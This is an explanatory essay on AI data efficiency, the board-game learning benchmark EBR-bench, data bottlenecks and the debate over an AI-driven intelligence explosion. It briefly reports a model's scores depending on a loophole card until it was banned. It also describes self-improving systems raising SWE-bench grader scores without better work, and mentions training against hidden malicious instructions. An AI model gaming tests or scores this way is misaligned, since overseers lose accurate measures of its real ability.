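Larger networks need less data to reach the same loss, and the brain is larger than any current model. Patel estimates that leading models have roughly five trillion parameters, so if a synapse is equivalent to about one parameter, the brain is 20 times as large. But under the corrected Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model would need about one-seventh as much data as a compute-optimal one. Patel, who puts the reduction at about tenfold, concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

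The limit is looser for leading models, because developers train them on more than the compute-optimal amount of text. In the extreme case of 100 times that amount, the formula allows a reduction of about 180-fold, which would still leave nearly a 300-fold gap if the original gap were 50,000-fold. However, researchers fitted the formula to language models, so it may not describe brains at all.

Network size could explain more of the gap in driving, because a car's network has to run on the car's own computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters stored in 4 bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. Driving systems may therefore need some of their extra miles of training data because their networks are small.

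Leading models also know far more than any person. One model can answer questions about law, medicine and chemistry in many languages, and by 2022 language models were better than people at predicting the next word. Nobody could learn to predict text as well as a leading model in a lifetime of reading, so the ratio of 50,000 or more in total words compares two learners with different knowledge. Much of the extra text supplies arbitrary facts. This breadth is a good reason not to treat the ratio as a measure of learning ability, though it doesn't explain why a single narrow skill takes so many examples.

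### Learning a board game by playing it

EBR-bench avoids many of these problems by giving people and models the same new task and the same number of attempts. Epoch AI built it around *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. Players explore a wilderness by playing cards. In the part of the game that the test covers, they can complete up to 21 objectives, which takes an experienced person two to four hours.

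Under the current procedure in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays the game ten times. The first eight games are for learning, and its score is the better of the last two. It has the rules, a card lookup tool and a map, but has to discover most of the strategy itself. When the record of play gets too long for the model's input, software replaces it with a summary, so the model has to keep notes to retain particular details.

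Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports almost no learning in its first results, with models' scores staying roughly flat over as many as 30 games. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored models from a year earlier only because they started higher. An experienced human player completed 20 of the 21 objectives.

The models kept making the same mistakes. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to damage and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight. The models also tried few decks, even though the choice of deck can double the best achievable score. A guide with an experienced player's advice gained them only 2 to 3.5 objectives, but a later, more detailed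 guide helped more.

Epoch AI then recruited 15 people from the benchmark creators' contacts to play using a similar text interface. Their experience varied, and two dropped out. Participants earned $30 an hour, with bonuses for high scores, and could play for up to 60 hours. The best of them completed all 21 objectives.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to average above the human median, and frontier models now occasionally match the top human performance. Astra's scores at first depended on a single card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card in September, and Astra's published score comes from games without it.

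A model can score high after ten games without having learned anything from the first eight. One that completes 15 objectives in both its first and tenth games starts better than one that improves from 3 to 8, but only the second has learned from playing. Epoch AI therefore runs each model again with only two games, tells it to score as high as possible immediately, and subtracts this result from the ten-game score. Both scores are the better of two games, so the longer run gains no advantage from having more chances at a lucky game.

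In July, this difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten games than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models completed two to three more. So models have begun to learn from playing the game, but it is less clear whether they learn as fast as people. Epoch AI measures human learning by comparing a person's last games with their first ones. This may overstate human learning, because people knew that their first games didn't count.

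The test may also understate what models can learn. Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, praised the game tasks but said that the test of learning was weakened by its failure to draw out models' full abilities. It found that models left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of strategy. It suggested making models reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each summary and giving them more games.

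Epoch AI began measuring learning with the two-game runs, which partly addressed the audit. It declined most of the audit's other suggestions because it regards managing notes as part of the ability it wants to measure. It had already tried 18 games, which made little difference. It accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't show the most that models can learn. Playing doesn't change the models' parameters, so anything they learn is in their notes and summaries.

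### What human learning proves

People acquire language and general competence from about 200 million words, a childhood of experience and at most 750 megabytes of inherited information. In learning theory, this is an upper bound on the data needed, so a learner with a comparable start and comparable experience does not inherently need trillions of tokens to do what people can do.

A machine might need fewer examples than a person, since nothing suggests that evolution found the most efficient learner possible. But a system that learns only from text might need more than 200 million words, because people also learn from their senses and from acting in the world.

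We can't tell from the human example how to build a system that learns from as little data as people do. The ratios of AI to human data are consistent with two interpretations. Some researchers take the gap as a sign that much better algorithms remain to be found, and others as a sign that human-like AI is far off because nobody knows how to close it.

Researchers have made some progress in small, well-defined settings. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system, learns to predict how a video game will respond, then uses those predictions to plan its moves and learn more from past play. With about two hours of play per game, it beat the standard human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It uses a lot of computation for each minute of play. Few language model developers have had reason to do the same while new text was easy to get. EfficientZero V2 did worst on games that require long exploration before any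 reward. In *Private Eye*, a detective game, it scored 100 points, while the human score is about 70,000.

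## Do data requirements limit how fast AI can improve?

Needing many examples slows a learner down only if the examples are slow to arrive. Suppose a system needs m new examples, r of them start each day, and each takes w days to show its result. Then

learning time ≥ m/r + w

because the last example can't start until about m/r days have passed, and its result comes w days after that. For the spam filter that was learning about "invoice", w was zero, because the user labelled each message on arrival, so everything depended on how much mail came in.

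A more efficient learning algorithm lowers m, and more workers, robots or laboratories raise r, but neither shortens w. Only examples that are new to the learner count towards r, so a thousand recordings of the same routine may add little more than one would. The formula leaves out computing time and failed attempts, so the true time will usually be longer.

### A thousand workers and a sixty-year trial

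Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, gives an example in which r is large. If 1,000 people in the same job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, the recordings would cover about 330 person-years of work.

Suppose a person masters that job in three years. An AI system that learned as efficiently as a person would have enough data after about a day. A system that needed 100 times as much data would have enough in just under four months. A system that needed 50,000 times as much, which is the ratio of ten trillion tokens to the number of words a person takes in by adulthood, would not have enough for 150 years, or for a year and a half if 100,000 people took part. So the plan requires AI to close most of the gap with human learning efficiency, though not all of it.

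The recordings also wouldn't include any five-year project from start to finish, and recording more workers wouldn't change that. The system therefore couldn't learn from the recordings which decisions in the first month led to good results in the fifth year.

In a trial of a drug against ageing, the waiting time, w, matters most. Even with ten million volunteers in their twenties, a company would have to wait decades to find out whether the drug made them live longer. Transformer puts the wait at perhaps 60 years, and reports that even people who expect very fast AI progress accept that there will be delays of this kind.

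Researchers can sometimes shorten the wait by asking a narrower question. Suppose 2 percent of 70-year-olds die each year, and a drug cuts that rate by a tenth. If 20,000 people take the drug and 20,000 don't, the group taking it should have about 190 fewer deaths after five years, more than three times the typical random variation. That would show that the drug helps people in their seventies, but not what it does over a lifetime.

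### Can AI research speed itself up?

AI research seems to produce data quickly, because many experiments run on computers and finish within hours or days. A software intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement of AI by AI research, without much growth in hardware. Davidson argues that a shortage of data would slow such an explosion but wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

The argument starts from the point where a company's AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers alone. Davidson accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay that point. After it, three kinds of shortage could matter.

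- **Data quantity** means more data of a kind the company already has, such as more encyclopedia articles.
- **Data quality** means better demonstrations of the same skills, such as an expert's solution in place of a student's.
- **Data coverage** means data on skills not yet represented, such as operating the machines in a factory.

Davidson doesn't expect the amount of data to be a problem. Software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. However, some improvements help only in very large training runs, and runs couldn't keep getting larger in an intelligence explosion without new hardware.

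Progress accelerates only if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software. Davidson thinks the dependence on scale might halve the returns to research effort, which could prevent an explosion, but he counts this as a shortage of compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that limited compute reduces the returns about threefold, to below the level needed for acceleration.

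#### Techniques that no human has written about

Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs, far more than from the paper that introduced it. If AI researchers invent a replacement, no such material will exist yet. They can write a few papers and add them to the next model's training data, but a model that needs many examples to learn won't master the technique from so few.

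Davidson calls this burden a paradigm tax. An AI company can either generate millions of worked examples of the new technique or avoid the need for them by passing over promising ideas, and either choice slows progress. The tax disappears once models can learn a technique from a few documents, as people do. AI might eventually have the advantage over people, because thousands of copies could practise a new technique at once, while even human experts would have little experience with it.

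#### Data better than the best human work

Companies now rely largely on skilled people to improve their training data. According to Forethought, OpenAI reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the best bankers, they can't supply better demonstrations, so the AI has to make its own. It might spend far longer than usual on a problem and then train on the result, much as AlphaZero trained on moves it had found by searching ahead.

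Davidson expects this to be harder but possible, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Losing human help could be serious, because better data saved more compute than better training recipes did in Patel and Han's experiments. But training data have been approaching the best human work for some time. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, which Davidson thinks plausible, the effect is probably small.

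#### Why a slower explosion might still accelerate

In an example from Forethought, AI with no shortage of data would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. A shortage lengthens these steps to six months and one and a half months. Both steps take 50 percent longer, but the second is still four times as fast as the first. Davidson would be surprised if the shortage more than doubled the total time, though this is a judgement rather than a calculation.

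The conclusion depends on the handicap being about the same at every step. If it multiplied the earlier step by 1.5 and the later one by 6, both would take six months and progress wouldn't accelerate. Davidson argues that the handicap should stay the same because human data are equally unavailable at both steps. But it could grow as AI improves if more capable systems take longer to test. Checking whether a model can write a short program takes minutes, while checking whether it can manage a year-long project may take a year.

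### Would AI discover a far more efficient way to learn?

For the wider economy, Davidson's forecast relies on AI inventing ways to learn from about as little data as people need. People show that such learning is possible. Davidson suggests several routes to it:

- better methods of training from scratch;
- in-context learning with a richer memory than a list of words;
- synthetic data built from a few real examples;
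- a completely new approach.

Past progress gives little reason to expect this soon. The 3.7-fold reduction in compute that Patel and Han attribute to better recipes took six years, and under the compute-optimal rule it corresponds to reducing the number of tokens by a factor of about 1.9. At that rate, closing a 50,000-fold gap would take about a century. If an intelligence explosion fitted ten years of such progress into one, it would reduce the data needed only about threefold.

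This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because developers had plenty of text and were mostly trying to save compute. When Kim and colleagues tried to save data instead, they achieved an estimated fivefold gain in data efficiency in a single project. Six or seven gains of that size would close the gap if they multiplied, but nobody has shown that they do.

Saving compute and saving data can also conflict. In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman discusses an estimate of how efficient AI could become, based on Chinchilla's scaling law. The estimate implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. Such a brain would need little compute to run but an enormous amount of experience. Tillman doubts the estimate, but it shows that forecasts of software progress don't necessarily imply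 a learner that needs less data.

Davidson is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human efficiency and is more hopeful about in-context learning. The recent results on *Earthborne Rangers* give some support to the hope about in-context learning, since models have begun to improve at the game by playing it. But they learned from ten games, which is much less experience than the years it can take to learn a job.

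A reader of Davidson's essay pointed to research taste, the judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, which researchers have to update as their field changes. If this requires learning from few examples, AI may need to learn as efficiently as humans before an intelligence explosion can begin. The version of the essay in Forethought's newsletter partly addresses this. It suggests that people would keep doing the parts of research for which there is little data, and that even without them, AI could compensate through constant checking and very long thinking. That seems feasible when mistakes show up quickly, but much less so when it takes a year to find out that a research direction was wrong.

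### Skills that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, made the opposing case several months before Davidson's analysis. In an interview with Transformer, Reed argued that AI research consists of many skills that take experience to learn, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computer clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has run.

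In the formula, Davidson expects AI to lower m, while Reed objects that r may be close to zero. Reed argues that improving sample efficiency by orders of magnitude achieves nothing when there are no relevant data. Even a system that could learn a skill from one example would have to wait until that example existed.

Recording people at work would raise r, but Reed doubts it would do so quickly. In the interview, Reed imagined that every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, described what they were doing and answered the AI's questions. Even then, developers would need months of recordings before they could start learning from them, and their first attempt would probably fail. Reed expects delays like these to stretch out rapid AI progress by several years.

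The objection that data requirements limit progress is weaker for AI research than for most other work, because AI companies can observe that research in their own workplaces. Davidson points out that if AI does badly at some research task, the company can study the failure, ask its own experts for help and build new training tasks. Every time a researcher corrects an AI assistant, the company gets an example of the judgement the assistant lacked, whereas it can't get examples of chip manufacturing as easily.

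Building the training tasks takes skilled people too. Reinforcement learning trains an AI in environments, which are simulated settings where it attempts a task and software scores the result. Reed recounts an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that one engineer spends about a week on an environment that fixes one observed failure. At that rate, a thousand engineers could produce around 50,000 environments a year, if that many people had the necessary skill.

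Some subjects may have few experts who can build training material. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions. McIntyre told Transformer that this work takes experts in attacking AI systems, that "only so many top red teamers" are available to hire, and that companies that try to expand too quickly "just produce slop". Trajectory Labs sells these environments, so it benefits if customers believe that expertise is scarce, but it also has a strong reason to automate the work if it can. The shortage might ease once AI can build good environments itself, which is one of the tasks an intelligence explosion would have to automate.

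#### Adding more agents

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI will help improve AI, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Data play only a small part in his argument.

Lambert thinks the research AI can automate is too narrow. An AI agent can work all night to lower a model's loss on one test, but the best human researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. Lambert estimates that in the later stages of training, over 90 percent of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance.

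Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, if a share s of a job has to happen in sequence, n workers can speed the job up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a tenth of the work is sequential, 100 agents finish the job 9.2 times as fast as one agent, and 10,000 agents are still less than 10 times as fast. Lambert adds that copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, so researchers would learn nothing new from many of their experiments. People also have to decide which projects get scarce computing power, and Lambert expects this to remain a minor source of delay.

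A faster researcher can shorten the sequential part, which extra researchers can't do. If that tenth of the work consists of thinking, an AI that thinks ten times as fast also shortens it. If it consists of waiting for a large training run to finish, faster thinking helps only by reducing the number of runs needed.

### What happened in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said that the company had built an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, agents at the company were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. But over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

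In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone. Success rates by type of task ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs for problems to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. The amount of public text about each task can't fully explain this gap, since the internet contains a lot of code but few records of people monitoring training runs. Monitoring may be easier, or OpenAI may have trained its agents more on its own monitoring work.

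Success doubled in seven months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that collecting data on research skills will hold AI back for years. The doubling doesn't show that AI has become more sample-efficient, though, because OpenAI could have achieved it by adding training data task by task. That would fit Reed's description of AI progress as a series of separate repairs.

#### Is research itself going faster?

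Completing more tasks doesn't necessarily speed up research as a whole. METR spent 11 weeks in the autumn studying this at Anthropic, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises its conclusions. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

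Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that would be most relevant to data.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why, if the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up individual researchers by much more than a factor of two.

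1. Better software is only one source of AI progress, alongside larger training runs. To double overall progress, software would have to improve two to three times as fast.
2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in software progress, or four- to ninefold.
3. As researchers use up the easier ideas, they need still more labour to keep up the pace, perhaps tenfold.

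Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. A survey at OpenAI suggests a much smaller one. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher there would give up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep the agents. If output rose in proportion to staff, agents would multiply each person's output by about 1.7. Both figures are based on people's impressions, and the companies may differ.

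Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less of the speed-up to AI. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling both research labor and compute doubles progress, and nearly half of that gain comes from the compute. Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its faster researchers more compute for experiments. After accounting for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI contributed less than half of the acceleration.

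Even by the lower estimates, AI makes a real contribution to research while still learning far less efficiently than people. This counts against the view that poor sample efficiency prevents AI from speeding up research at all. Lambert's forecast of roughly linear progress also looks less likely than it did in March, though one year of faster progress could be a one-time jump rather than the start of a steady acceleration.

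#### Judgement and taste

The evidence fits the sceptics better on work that is hard to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended METR's tests of AI systems to longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of these tasks was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

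By contrast, in TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. The system got a quick numerical score after each experiment, whereas METR's staff couldn't provide such a score for the quality of a new test. So AI seems to have developed some research taste, mainly where it can get fast feedback.

Drawing on METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Such an AI would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated AI research with fixed compute and human labour, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of the simulations. The speed at which AI comes to need less compute for the same research accounted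 for 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than all the other factors combined.

### From the data centre to the workplace

An AI that had mastered AI research would still have to learn other jobs. Davidson agrees that it would need real data from them, but expects a small amount to be enough, because learning algorithms transfer between subjects much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method can train a network to play either game. Engineers developed the Transformer for text and then found that it worked for images, sound and robot control. The human ability to learn evolved among hunters, and people now use it to learn string theory.

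These examples are good evidence that a learning method can be useful far from where it originated, but weaker evidence that it needs little data there. AlphaZero's method transferred, but it still had to learn Go from scratch over many millions of games. There is also no simulator for running a hospital as exact as the rules of a board game.

Reed doubts that AI researchers inside a data centre could tell which learning algorithm was best for the outside world. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A system that improved itself against such tests could keep raising its scores without getting much better at the work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

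Davidson proposes developing a learning method on some digital tasks and then testing it on very different ones. For example, researchers could develop it on mathematics and programming, then see how quickly it learns an online game, specialist accounting software or an old government computer system. This would catch a method that worked only for mathematics. But it might miss a bias that suits all digital tasks, such as the assumption that every action has an immediate and exact result, which would be wrong in a factory.

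#### Data that only customers can create

Most text about a job describes it or gives advice rather than recording someone doing it step by step. Reed compares learning from such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the code people leave behind is the work itself.

Recording workers could supply the missing steps, but Reed argues that some information doesn't exist until people act. A company can't know whether customers will buy a new product until it offers them one, and a simulation can't include preferences they haven't yet revealed. On this view, AI has to enter the economy to become good at most jobs, so it would improve only as fast as sales and elections happen. A very capable AI could probably predict many customers' choices from past ones, and it could outperform human firms without removing the uncertainty, since they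 face it too. But like any firm, it would still need trials to learn which of its guesses were right.

#### Will firms share what they know?

Firms hold many of the records that AI would need, and they have reasons not to share them. If a firm lets an AI company train on its data, its competitors may soon be able to buy the same skill. AI companies currently attract business customers by promising not to train on the customers' data.

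Davidson expects high prices to persuade many firms to sell their data, since an AI company could earn more from the data across the whole economy than any one firm could. Alternatively, the AI company could train a separate model that only the firm supplying the data could use. Legal limits, employees who don't want to train their replacements, and slowness could delay such deals. But once one firm in a competitive industry accepted, its rivals would find it hard to refuse. Davidson guesses that in such industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

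Separate models would preserve each firm's advantage but divide up the data. If the 1,000 recorded workers were split evenly among 100 firms that shared no data, each firm's AI would have 3.3 person-years to learn from instead of 330. That might be enough for a system that learned like a person, but not for one that needed ten times as much data.

Bargaining can also fail when everyone would gain from a deal. In a footnote, Forethought imagines three companies that supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and make $1 each.

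- If all three sell their data, the industry makes $9, or $3 for each company.
- If only two sell, the industry makes $5, but the third company now controls the scarce ingredient and takes $4. The other two share $1, less than the $2 they made before.

Each company would rather be the one that holds out, so an agreement among all three may collapse. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is. Reed thinks data owners have more power than they realise, and that AI companies might get around them by entering industries and running the businesses themselves. The AI companies would then own the data, but they would have to wait for their own customers.

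#### Cars and robots

Self-driving cars have improved slowly because they have to learn in the physical world. Transformer cites a case study by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that compares them with AlphaZero. Both improve through repeated practice, but driving has taken decades while chess took hours, because safety and practical problems limit how quickly the cars can go through each round of learning. A company can't put a million untested cars on the road to collect data faster, so data comes in slowly until the cars are already fairly good.

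A more efficient learner would still need testing. A car that learned to drive as quickly as a teenager would still have to complete the 275 million test miles without a death, because that number depends on how rare deaths are, not on how the car learned. A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover the distance in about 46 days by driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, but this would require permission to put 10,000 unproven cars on the roads.

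The same calculation applies to robots. If a robot needed as many attempts to learn a one-minute task as AlphaZero needed games of chess, 44 million, one robot would take 84 years and a thousand would take a month. This assumes that nothing breaks and nobody has to reset the task between attempts. Simulation can replace many of these attempts if it reproduces the relevant physics, such as how cloth folds or how a wet glass slips.

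### The premises in dispute

Davidson and the sceptics agree that AI needs real data to do real jobs and that some experiments can't be sped up. They disagree about four premises, and different evidence would help settle each one.

| Premise | Davidson | The sceptics | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can take over AI research before it learns as efficiently as people | Yes, with many copies, fast thinking and constant checking | Reed and Lambert doubt that it will acquire the judgement to find new approaches | AI systems choosing research directions that prove better than people's choices |
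| The lack of human data slows every step by about the same factor | Yes, so progress still accelerates | Lambert expects each advance to be harder than the last | The cost of useful training data for successive generations of models |
| AI can perfect a general learning algorithm mostly on digital tasks | Yes, by testing it on very different ones | Reed thinks it needs a wide range of real problems | A method developed only on digital tasks that learns a physical job from little data |
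| Workplace data will become available quickly | Yes, within about a year in competitive industries | Reed expects slow collection through use in the economy | Large firms selling their records or accepting separate models |

The answers can differ between AI research and the rest of the economy. If the first two premises hold and the others fail, AI could improve very quickly at research, mathematics and programming, but learn nursing, construction and drug development only as fast as people and experiments supply the data.
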